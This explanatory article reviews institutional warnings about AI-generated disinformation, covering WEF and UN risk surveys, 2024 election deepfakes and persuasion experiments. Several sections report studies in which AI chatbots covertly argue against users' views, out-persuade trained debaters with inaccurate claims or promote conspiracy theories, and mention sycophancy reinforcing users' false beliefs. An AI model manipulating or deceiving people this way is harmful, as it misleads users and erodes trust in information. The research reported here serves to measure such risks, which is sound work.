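# Warnings that AI-generated disinformation is a serious global risk: the institutions and their evidence

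## What the warning claims and what kinds of evidence bear on it

AI-generated disinformation is false or misleading material that someone makes with artificial intelligence and spreads to deceive people. It may be a news article written by a language model, a cloned voice, a photograph of an event that never happened, or posts from several hundred automated accounts. Since 2024, three kinds of institution have warned that it is a serious global risk. In its 2024 ranking, the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, named misinformation and disinformation the top global risk for the next two years. The International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of research, covers the use of general-purpose AI (AI that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots) to manipulate people. AI companies publish accounts of propagandists they have caught using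 their models.

The warning combines four claims: that AI makes deception cheaper or better, that more deception therefore reaches people, that it changes their minds, and that societies are worse off as a result. Evidence for the first claim is plentiful and easily mistaken for evidence of the others.

### Terms

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. If a forger posts a doctored photograph to deceive people, that is disinformation, but someone who then shares it in good faith is spreading only misinformation.

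An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) deliberately adopt a definition that does not depend on whether the message is true. An operation can consist entirely of accurate news stories posted by fake accounts posing as citizens. Some operations don't try to persuade anybody, only to crowd out a story that embarrasses their sponsor. Analysts call an operation state-linked when evidence ties it to a government or its contractors, even if nobody has proved that the government ordered it.

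A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The word comes from pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) extended it in *Deep Fakes* to cover all highly realistic digital falsification, and many writers have followed. A deepfake can be satire or a film effect, and becomes disinformation when someone passes it off as real.

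### From production to harm

False content causes harm at the end of a series of steps. Someone produces it, someone distributes it, people notice it, some of them change their beliefs, and some of those people then act differently or lose trust in something. AI affects some of these steps much more than others.

AI changes disinformation most at the production stage. Goldstein and colleagues compare a propagandist who writes posts with one who only checks a machine's drafts. Suppose both earn a wage w per hour, the writer produces H posts an hour, and the checker reads R drafts an hour. If each draft costs c to generate and a share p of drafts is usable, a usable post costs w/H by hand and (c + w/R)/p by machine. Generating a short text with an existing model costs almost nothing, so c can be ignored and the machine is cheaper whenever R/H is greater than 1/p. If one draft in five is usable,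 the machine is cheaper as long as the checker can read more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post. The models of 2022 could meet this condition without much difficulty, and current models meet it easily. But the calculation covers only writing, so an organisation that spends a tenth of its budget on writers saves at most a tenth when writing becomes free.

Models also write well in the target audience's language, and clumsy language has exposed many operations. Investigators have spotted foreign operators by a misused idiom, or by a backtick where a native typist would put an apostrophe. They have also found networks of accounts because every account pasted the same text. Long articles were harder still to fake by hand. Goldstein and colleagues recount how the invented journalists of Inside Syria Media Center, a front for Russian military intelligence, began to plagiarise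 one another, until an editor who had received a submission noticed and started asking questions. A language model would have written original articles for each of them in seconds.

AI can make fake pictures and sound more realistic, and a case from 2018 suggests how much that matters. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, a photograph showed the student campaigner Emma González tearing up a shooting target. Someone circulated a doctored version that showed her tearing up the US Constitution, and many people believed it. *Deep Fakes* names three things that limited the damage: the genuine image was already widely circulated, journalists were watching the story closely, and the fakes were poor. Better AI removes the third limit. The first two depend on how much attention an event gets, so a convincing fake about an obscure town councillor may be harder to correct than one about a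 president.

Distributing disinformation is a different problem from producing it. A propagandist needs accounts that the platforms have not closed, followers, a website that people visit, or a reporter willing to repeat the claim. AI helps marginally by supplying faces and life stories for invented people, and varied wording that gets past filters built to catch repetition. These can make a small group look like a crowd, but they do not supply an audience. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it.

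There are exceptions in places where somebody will read, or at least count, whatever arrives. In 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, an early language model, to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers later could not tell them from comments by people. In a larger field experiment, which Goldstein and colleagues also describe, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics, and there was no difference on others. In both cases the main obstacle was writing the messages, which AI removed, because the senders did not need to win followers to reach their readers.

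Posting disinformation does not guarantee that people will see it, since most posts get little attention. Goldstein and colleagues cite research on the 2016 US election, which found that 1% of Twitter users saw 80% of the fake news. Items spread beyond such a cluster mostly because people share them. *Deep Fakes* reports a study of 126,000 stories on Twitter in which users were 70% more likely to retweet falsehoods than accurate news, while automated accounts spread both at the same rate. The researchers guessed that the false stories seemed more novel. AI can produce novel stories in bulk and test which ones spread, but people were already drawn to novelty.

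At the next link, belief, AI offers two things that human propagandists could never provide on a large scale: messages tailored to each reader and interactive conversation. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, imagine a companion chatbot that asks its user about last night's political debate and then sows doubts about one of the candidates. They also describe a cruder method. People tend to drift towards what they think those around them believe, so large numbers of automated accounts can move opinion just by making a view look popular. Even with AI, people are hard to move against attitudes they already hold, and they hear from other sources. Controlled experiments do find that AI-written messages and AI conversations shift stated opinions, but the researchers deliver the material to participants themselves, so the experiments don't test distribution or exposure.

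Behaviour is the hardest link to observe. A rare clear case came in 2016, when Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake Facebook pages to call both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, events that would not have happened without it. But a study of American Twitter users in late 2017 found that interacting with the same agency's accounts had no substantial effect on political attitudes or engagement. Both predate language models that could write passable propaganda. They suggest that even a well-funded operation with human writers could sometimes bring people out to protest without measurably affecting opinion, and cheaper writing alone does not obviously change that.

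### Believing what is false and doubting what is true

The chain above ends with a person believing something false. A second harm is that people stop believing things that are true, and this does not require every step in the chain.

*Deep Fakes* gave this harm its best-known name, the "liar's dividend". A politician who was genuinely recorded taking a bribe could commission a fake that seems to contradict the recording, but an expert might expose the forgery. He could instead call the real recording a deepfake, which requires no technology, only a public that has heard how convincing fakes can be. *Deep Fakes* therefore argues that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger. Goldstein and colleagues cite survey experiments in which people who had been taught about deepfakes became more likely to think that real videos were fake. These experiments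 support the psychological part of the argument, but they do not settle whether liars escape consequences this way.

Similarly, an operation that is clumsy, quickly caught and widely reported can still make people distrust honest sources. In *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, a 2026 background paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy, Şimşek describes fakes that imitate trusted news outlets, even cloning their presenters' voices, and so damage credibility that the outlets took years to earn. The paper also stresses that fabrication has become cheap while checking remains slow, skilled work.

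False belief and lost trust call for different evidence. The harm from false belief depends largely on how many people saw a fake and how many it convinced. A fake that convinced nobody may still reduce trust, so low viewing figures don't rule out that harm. This makes the warning about lost trust hard to refute, but it is also hard to confirm because, as Chesney and Citron acknowledge, confidence in the news was falling for other reasons well before deepfakes arrived. Issuing a warning may also add to the distrust.

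### Where the warning came from

The fear of machine-written propaganda took its present form in February 2019, when OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed misleading news articles, online impersonation, and automated abuse and spam among the likely misuses, and argued that such technologies were lowering the cost of disinformation campaigns. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model and published a much smaller one. It also told the public to become more sceptical of text online, which is sensible advice, but wider scepticism also makes it easier for liars to dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

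Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, some saying that the model was nothing special and that the secrecy was a bid for publicity. The digital-rights group EFF took no side on whether OpenAI should withhold the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without substantiating them.

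OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, a "staged release" meant to give people time to study each version before the next. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's output, and the three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, in order of size. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, but after nine months OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.

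*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI based that finding on monitoring public websites and forums, where amateurs and middling programmers talk. Most of the people who discussed misuse there did not understand the technology. State-backed groups, which had the most skill and the strongest motive, do not plan in public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that they could not rule them out. The finding is therefore more reassuring about amateurs than about state-backed groups.

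Goldstein and colleagues took up the question again in a January 2023 report, a collaboration between researchers from OpenAI, Georgetown University and Stanford University that grew out of a 2021 workshop of 30 specialists. They expected falling costs to draw in more propagandists, and propaganda-for-hire firms to gain ground. Campaigns would grow in scale, and expensive tactics, such as testing a message on one platform before taking it to others, would become cheap. They also expected new tactics, especially chatbots that try to persuade one person at a time. Propagandists who knew little about their target's language and culture would be able to produce more persuasive content, and the content would be harder to discover once accounts stopped pasting identical text.

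They were highly confident that language models would be useful to influence operations, but called many of the other changes "possibilities rather than inevitabilities". Most of their predictions concern how propagandists work, and they said they did not know whether influence operations of any kind had an impact in proportion to the attention these operations get. They also noted that the known operations are probably an undercount, because influence operations are designed to stay secret.

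### Three kinds of evidence

The warnings issued since 2024 address that gap with three kinds of evidence. The World Economic Forum relies on a perception survey, which shows how severe its respondents think a risk is, and so what worries people with influence, but not how much harm the risk has done. The International AI Safety Report reviews research. It can show what studies have established about particular links in the chain, especially the change of belief, and where studies conflict, but it cannot supply real-world measurements that nobody has made. The AI companies offer detected cases, which show that real propagandists use the models and what they use them for. These cases cannot show how many propagandists escaped notice, especially among those using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker seeing.

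## The World Economic Forum's risk ranking

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) was the nineteenth edition of an annual report based on an opinion survey. The Forum surveyed people in its own networks between 4 September and 9 October 2023, about ten months after the release of ChatGPT. According to the report's appendix on method, it received 1,852 responses and kept 1,490 after removing those that took under two minutes or looked like repeats. Of the respondents, 48% worked in the private sector, 19% in academia, 12% in government, 10% in civil society and 9% in international organisations. The Forum calls them experts, but they rated risks ranging from inflation to infectious disease, and no one is an expert in all of them.

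Respondents scored 34 risks from 1 (low severity) to 7 (high severity), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. Severity meant the likely global impact on people, the economy or the environment, and the Forum did not ask separately about probability for these two periods. It ranked the risks by average score. "Misinformation and disinformation", listed as a single risk, came first over two years, up 15 places from the previous edition. Over ten years it came fifth, behind four environmental risks.

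Business, government, academia, civil society and international organisations each ranked misinformation and disinformation first or second among risks over the next two years. It ranked first overall, but its average score was 4.7 on a seven-point scale, only half a point above interstate armed conflict, which ranked fifth with 4.2.

The Forum defined the risk as persistent false information, whether or not it is meant to deceive, that spreads widely through the media and makes the public much more distrustful of facts and authority. Respondents were therefore rating false information that had already spread widely and changed people's minds. The disputed part of the warning is whether propagandists can achieve this, with or without AI, and the survey could not test that.

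In a second Forum survey, more than 11,000 business leaders in 113 economies picked the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. Misinformation's rank varied widely among countries with elections approaching. It came first in India but sixth in the United States, 11th in Britain and Mexico, 18th in Indonesia and 22nd in South Africa.

### Where the survey mentioned AI

The item that topped the two-year ranking covers all false information and does not mention AI. The Forum did mention AI in a separate question, which let respondents choose up to five risks from a list of 20 as the most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024. "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" came second with 53%, after extreme weather with 66%. The list offered no other kind of misinformation, so the 53% may include people who were worried about false information in general.

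The survey also listed "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as a separate risk. It ranked sixth in severity over ten years but 29th of 34 over two years, the period for which misinformation ranked first.

The Forum linked AI to the top ranking mainly in the chapter it wrote to accompany the numbers, drawing on its own staff and outside specialists. It argued that easy-to-use AI models had already caused an explosion of falsified content, and that anyone could now clone a voice or make a counterfeit website without special skills.

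### Elections, unrest and censorship

The Forum's main worry in the chapter was elections. Close to three billion people were due to vote within two years, and the Forum expected several disinformation campaigns to run at once and overwhelm the social media companies. Labels would not solve the problem, because a fabricated video can anger people even when they know it is fake. If voters then doubted that a new government had won fairly, this could lead to protests, hate crimes or civil confrontation, and in extreme cases to terrorism or the collapse of a state. The Forum added that a campaign might not need fakes if it could persuade people that real material was fabricated, which is the liar's dividend.

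The Forum also warned that some governments might act too slowly because they were wary of restricting speech, while others would use the fight against false information as a reason to decide what is true and silence opponents. It noted that Belarus and Nicaragua had imprisoned people for online speech, that people had been killed for it in Myanmar and Iran, and that Twitter and YouTube had agreed in January 2023 to remove links to a BBC documentary in India.

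The passage on censorship is better supported than the passage on elections, which mostly describes what could happen. The censorship passage cites actions governments and platforms had already taken, none of which required AI. The warning itself also creates a risk of censorship, since a government looking for a reason to censor can quote it.

### The ranking since 2024

| Risk and horizon | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
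|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation, two years | 1st | 1st | 2nd |
| Misinformation and disinformation, ten years | 5th | 5th | 4th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI, two years | 29th | 31st | 30th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI, ten years | 6th | 6th | 5th |

Misinformation kept first place in the 2025 edition, which drew on more than 900 respondents, according to *Environmental Risks Dominate Ten-Year Horizon*, a summary by the sustainable-development institute IISD. The World Economic Forum noted that concern had stayed high after a year of "super elections". Misinformation was also the highest-ranked non-environmental risk over ten years (Euronews, 2025).

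The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranked geoeconomic confrontation, meaning states' use of sanctions, trade restrictions and similar measures against each other, as the top risk over the next two years. It had ranked 14th in 2024 and ninth in 2025, and the Forum connected its rise to a year of uncertainty over trade policy. This suggests the short-term ranking follows the news quite closely. Misinformation had also risen sharply in the first survey after ChatGPT appeared. Younger respondents in the 2026 edition still rated misinformation above geoeconomic confrontation.

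For 2026 itself, 7% of respondents chose misinformation as the top risk, placing it fifth. That figure is not directly comparable with the 53% of two years earlier, because the World Economic Forum changed the question in the 2025 edition. Respondents now chose one risk from 33, and the option no longer specified AI. The most popular answer, geoeconomic confrontation, got only 18%.

Respondents ranked adverse outcomes of AI 25 places higher over ten years than over two. The Forum suggested that the short-term rank was low because respondents may think these harms are still distant, or may count them under other headings, such as war and misinformation. The second explanation would help support the link between AI and the misinformation ranking. However, the survey did not ask respondents how they had categorized their concerns, so the results don't show how much of the concern about misinformation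 is concern about AI.

### The United Nations survey

The United Nations (2025) asked similar questions of a different group for its first Global Risk Report. It surveyed 1,111 people in 136 countries between February and May 2024. Only about 10% came from business, while 39% were risk specialists and academics and 35% came from civil society organisations. The UN also asked separately how likely each risk was by 2050 and how severe it would be, then combined the answers into a measure of importance.

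Misinformation and disinformation ranked third of 28 risks, behind climate change inaction and large-scale pollution. Asked when each risk would seriously harm a large part of humanity, 84% of respondents said misinformation was already doing so, a higher share than for any other risk. It was also among the five risks that respondents thought international institutions were least prepared for. It ranked in the top ten in six of the seven world regions, all except North Africa and Western Asia, where war ranked high.

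The two surveys' agreement shows that the worry extends well beyond the business people who make up half of the Forum's sample. The agreement is weaker evidence that the worry is correct, because both groups follow the same news and the UN compiled its list of risks from more than 40 earlier risk reports. Like the Forum, the UN listed AI separately from misinformation, in 17th place together with other frontier technologies. Its definition of that item mentioned misinformation as a possible effect, so a respondent worried about AI-made propaganda could have counted it under either risk.

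The UN defended the use of perceptions on the grounds that what people in authority believe about a risk affects what they are willing to do about it. For example, the findings of its own opinion survey led Secretary-General António Guterres to promise a task team on risks to the "information ecosystem", which would study how false information affects the UN's work and how to respond. That research could also check the survey's findings. IISD listed the task team among the commitments when the UN released the survey report in July 2025.

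In the second survey, of 1,300 people in 155 countries, large-scale war rose 16 places in perceived imminence, more than any other risk, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), in *聯合國報告* ("UN report"), wrote that environmental threats, misinformation and pandemics had dominated two years before, and that geopolitical tension, war and the weakening of the rule of law had since become central. Respondents still thought that misinformation feeds geopolitical tension. The United Nations found that concern about AI and frontier technologies rose sharply over the same period, so concern about AI and concern about misinformation do not simply move together.

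### What happened in the elections

The Forum had warned that false information might "radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" by about the start of 2026. The most direct check on AI's role in this was the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University. They examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024.

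Thirty-nine of the cases showed no intent to deceive. Campaigns used AI to translate speeches or improve their leaflets, satirists used it to make jokes, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. In Indonesia's presidential election, the main use of AI was to create a likeable cartoon version of the winner, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses.

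For the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that creating the same deception without AI, by hiring an actor, a video editor or someone skilled with Photoshop, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each time. The News Literacy Project catalogued false claims about the 2024 US election and found seven times as many "cheap fakes", made with older methods such as slowing down or selectively cutting video, as AI-made items.

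The best-known American case fits this account. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reported that the magician who made the recording spent 20 minutes and $1 on it. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. A voice impersonator would have cost more, but not enough to stop a consultant. AI also did not drive the two big falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. PolitiFact also quoted a more worried researcher, Daniel Schiff, who thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties and cementing false impressions of candidates.

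The 78 cases are limited evidence because the database contains only what somebody noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the low total could mean either few deepfakes or many missing entries. A list of this kind will tend to miss AI-written posts, which are much harder to recognise than fake videos. The cost comparison is also made per item, and a few hundred dollars, which is little for one video, is a lot for each of ten thousand personalised messages.

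Kapoor and Narayanan's deeper argument is that people seek out claims that suit what they already believe and care little about their quality, so more and better fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review also published by the Knight Institute. They argued that fears about AI and elections went beyond the evidence, because persuading voters is hard whatever tool a campaign uses. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) also describes much political use of AI as open, but gives a different explanation, that influencers and consultants make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote rather than attack, to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If that is right, it offers less reassurance about anonymous or foreign operators, who have no reputation to protect.

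Romania is the closest case to the disruption that the Forum predicted. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom pollsters had barely noticed, won the first round of the presidential election after a surge of support on TikTok. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. Declassified intelligence documents described coordinated accounts and paid influencers, although Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The court's ruling mentioned artificial intelligence along with other digital technologies, but the published evidence was mainly about hidden money and organised promotion, and gave little sign that AI-made content had won him votes. Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that helped him. The case shows that online manipulation, or the suspicion of it, can lead a court to annul an election.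 Critics of the annulment, including US Vice President JD Vance, thought it harmed democracy more than the alleged manipulation did, which is close to the Forum's other fear, that governments will overreact.

The Forum maintained its position in its 2026 report, which named seven countries, including the United States, India, Ireland and Argentina, whose recent elections "had to contend with" fabricated content. Dawn's *Geo-economic confrontation emerges as top risk for 2026* quotes the passage. It shows that fakes circulated, which Kapoor and Narayanan do not dispute, but not whether the fakes changed anything.

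### Whether misinformation deserves the rank

Researchers were arguing about misinformation in general while the Forum's ranking was making headlines, and *Nature* published both sides in June 2024. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed behavioural research and concluded that public debate did not match it. They found that most people see little false or inflammatory content online, that exposure is concentrated in a narrow fringe who seek it out, and that the evidence does not support treating social media as a main cause of problems such as polarisation. They still wanted platforms held to account for what that fringe sees, and warned that the harm may be worse outside the United States and Western Europe, where data were scant.

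Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) replied to this kind of scepticism, though not to that article, in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*. They pointed to false beliefs that remain widespread long after evidence disproved them, such as the belief that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. They also defended researchers who study and counter misinformation, whom politicians had begun to attack as self-appointed judges of truth.

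Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. Studies of exposure typically count visits to unreliable websites or posts that link to them, and by that measure misinformation is rare. This measure mostly misses false claims that a president repeats on television, which can reach most of a country. The belief in a stolen election spread this way and helped bring a violent crowd to the US Capitol in January 2021. Misinformation can therefore do serious harm even when average exposure is low. But this example is weak evidence that AI adds to the danger, because a speaker with an audience of that size does not need cheaper content.

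The Forum has since moved some way towards this broader view. *The Future of Information Integrity*, which it published in November 2026, treats generative AI as one pressure on reliable information alongside recommendation algorithms, falling trust in institutions and the changing economics of the media. Neither article in *Nature* tested misinformation's first-place ranking by comparing it with war or extreme weather, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Researchers can count the deaths from a war, but they have no agreed unit for the damage done by a false belief, so misinformation's rank depends on how respondents choose to weigh it.

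## The International AI Safety Report on manipulation

The International AI Safety Report reviews experiments that measure how false messages affect readers, which opinion surveys cannot measure. Governments asked for the series at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international bodies, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts. China nominated a member for both full editions. The United States nominated one for 2025 but is not among the countries listed for 2026.

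The report's writers have full discretion over its content and recommend no policy. They include sceptics such as Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the Knight Institute's study of election deepfakes and worked on both full editions of the report. The UK AI Security Institute, which helps run the secretariat, also employs several of the researchers behind the largest persuasion experiments.

### How the assessment changed

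The series began with an interim report in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), includes a section on the "manipulation of public opinion". Propagandists once had to choose between producing a few careful articles and many crude ones. General-purpose AI largely removes that trade-off, so malicious actors can produce potentially persuasive content "at unprecedented scale". Readers often cannot tell this content from human writing, and they overestimate their ability to do so.

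The same section found no scientific consensus on how this would affect society. Only eight of the 99 fake-news studies in one review had tried to measure direct effects. Some researchers argued that propagandists were limited mainly by distribution, in which case cheaper or better fakes should change little. The International AI Safety Report found strong evidence for the production of content but sparse evidence for every later step. It attributed the sparse evidence to gaps in research and did not treat it as proof that campaigns fail.

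The new evidence since the interim report was modest. In one experiment, people judged AI-written fake news about 20% less accurate than human-written fake news, but shared both at similar rates of about 12%. People apparently share some stories without finding them especially believable.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues renamed the section "Influence and manipulation". They described real-world use of AI to influence people as "documented but not yet widespread", partly because AI companies' investigations had found little sign that people widely shared the content. The text below that heading is more cautious, reporting limited systematic evidence that such manipulation is widespread or effective, so there may be manipulation that nobody has measured.

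The 2026 edition also gives more attention to emotional exploitation and to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. ChatGPT's weekly users had grown from 200 million to 700 million in a year, and tens of millions of people were using AI companions. A chatbot can reinforce a lonely user's false belief without any propagandist. This is dangerous, but it is not disinformation, so part of the 2026 edition concerns a different problem from the one in the Forum's ranking. The edition also has a narrower scope, risks from the most advanced AI, which was meant to complement work on broader concerns such as human rights, including that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

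### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers typically ask people how much they agree with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assign some people to read a persuasive message or talk to a persuasive chatbot, and the rest to a control group, then ask everyone again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final answers. If the first group averages 62 and the control group 50, the effect is 12 percentage points. Because assignment is random, other influences, such as that day's news, should affect both groups equally.

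A 12-point effect on this scale could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, so it does not mean that 12% of people changed sides. In experiments that record the share of people who agree with a statement, a 12-point effect means that 12 more people in every hundred agree. Bengio and colleagues caution that the studies they selected measured effects in different ways, so the figures below are best compared across a row, not down a column.

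| Material | Participants | Effect of AI | Effect of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda articles | 8,221 | 21.2 points | 23 points |
| Written messages on policy | 25,982 | 9 points | 8 points |
| Conversations about policy | 76,977 | 12 points | not tested |
| Conversations about trivia questions | 1,242 | 17 points | 9 points |

The human articles in the first row were real covert propaganda, and the AI versions persuaded readers almost as well. In the study of policy messages, the AI messages were one point ahead. AI-written text therefore gives a propagandist much the same persuasive effect for far less money. These results are stronger evidence that AI lowers the cost of deception than that it makes each message more convincing.

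Conversation gives AI more of an edge. The third row comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, who compared chatbots with single AI-written messages. Talking to the model was 41% more persuasive than reading its message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, a gain of about three points in each case. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect. (Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, puts the number of people in this research at more than 42,000. Participants could have more than one conversation, which may explain the difference from the table.)

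The same research found that persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.6 points. This is slow growth for an enormous expense, and developers have cheaper options. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) notes that training a model further to persuade, or telling it to pack its answers with facts, mattered more than its size. Tailoring arguments to the individual, one of the older fears about AI propaganda, did little. Across the wider literature, Bengio and colleagues found that tailoring added about three points in some studies and little or nothing in others.

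### AI against trained persuaders

The 2026 edition concluded that AI was often at least as persuasive as people with no special training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included the top performers from an online persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the topics, received about eight hours' pay for preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

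Untrained people moved opinion by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9, the tournament's best performers by 7.2 and elite debaters by 8.3. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' average rose to 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be chance, but they still moved opinion less than the AI did.

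The coached debaters matched the AI's persuasiveness only when the researchers made it write more like a human, limiting its replies to about 50 words and delaying them by a minute and a half. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and began almost at once. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Persuasion correlated closely with the number of claims, and less closely with the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims. This helps propagandists, who can supply invented facts more quickly than real ones.

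The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The money was real, but it was a small sum that the researchers had just provided. Giving to a well-known charity is also very different from changing a vote.

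Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

AI persuasion causes the harm these warnings describe only if it also works for falsehoods. Bengio and colleagues listed this as a gap in the evidence, and *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) addresses it. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Instructing a model to use only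 accurate information greatly weakened its case for a conspiracy, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to make one. Neither safeguard would stop a propagandist who runs an open-weight model and writes the instructions himself. However, a later correction did reverse the false belief.

### Eight weeks outside the laboratory

All these experiments presented participants with an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary chatbot use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

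Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Much of the gap between the 21 points and the 12 points in the table above may be due to different units. If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 30, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would be about 11 points.

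Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through a political argument. The field experiment covered only one policy, and its result reflects both how often the subject came up and how well the chatbot argued when it did. A chatbot that raised politics itself might have a larger effect, though it would also be easier to notice. Despite these limits, the experiment provides the best evidence so far on covert persuasion in everyday use, and the effect it measured was tiny.

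### Reach multiplied by effect

A tiny effect can matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose one operation gets 500 people to hold a long conversation with a chatbot and raises the share who support its cause by 12 points, gaining 60 supporters. Another shows a weak message to 500,000 people and raises support by only 1 point, gaining 5,000. To match that, the chatbot operation would need nearly 42,000 conversations. At 14 minutes each, the typical length in most of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, those would take human persuaders more than 9,700 hours. With AI, the operation wouldn't have to pay people for those hours, but it would still have to find nearly 42,000 people willing to talk.

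The calculation doesn't account for persuasion fading over time. If the effect of the conversations faded as quickly as it did in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about nine of the 60 supporters would remain after several months. Weak messages that people see repeatedly may fade at a different rate. The calculation also leaves out opposing campaigns and corrections, which Costello and colleagues found can undo a false belief. Finally, it counts every supporter equally, even though 60 in a closely fought district might decide a seat and 5,000 spread across safe districts would not.

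### Is distribution really the bottleneck?

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the hard part. He made a similar case in 2023 with Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier in *Misinformation reloaded?*, which argued that making falsehoods more plentiful, better or more personalised would have little effect because people's demand for them is limited. The 2026 edition adds that people have more to lose from a wrong belief in real life than in a study.

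The evidence on costs only partly supports this argument. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) counted the cost of both reaching voters and persuading them. Bengio and colleagues cite this study for the point that distribution often costs more than writing. But the study also estimated, in the figures that Simon quotes, that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 for traditional campaigning. Distribution therefore limits the saving to roughly a quarter to a half, which is still substantial. Models have improved since then. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

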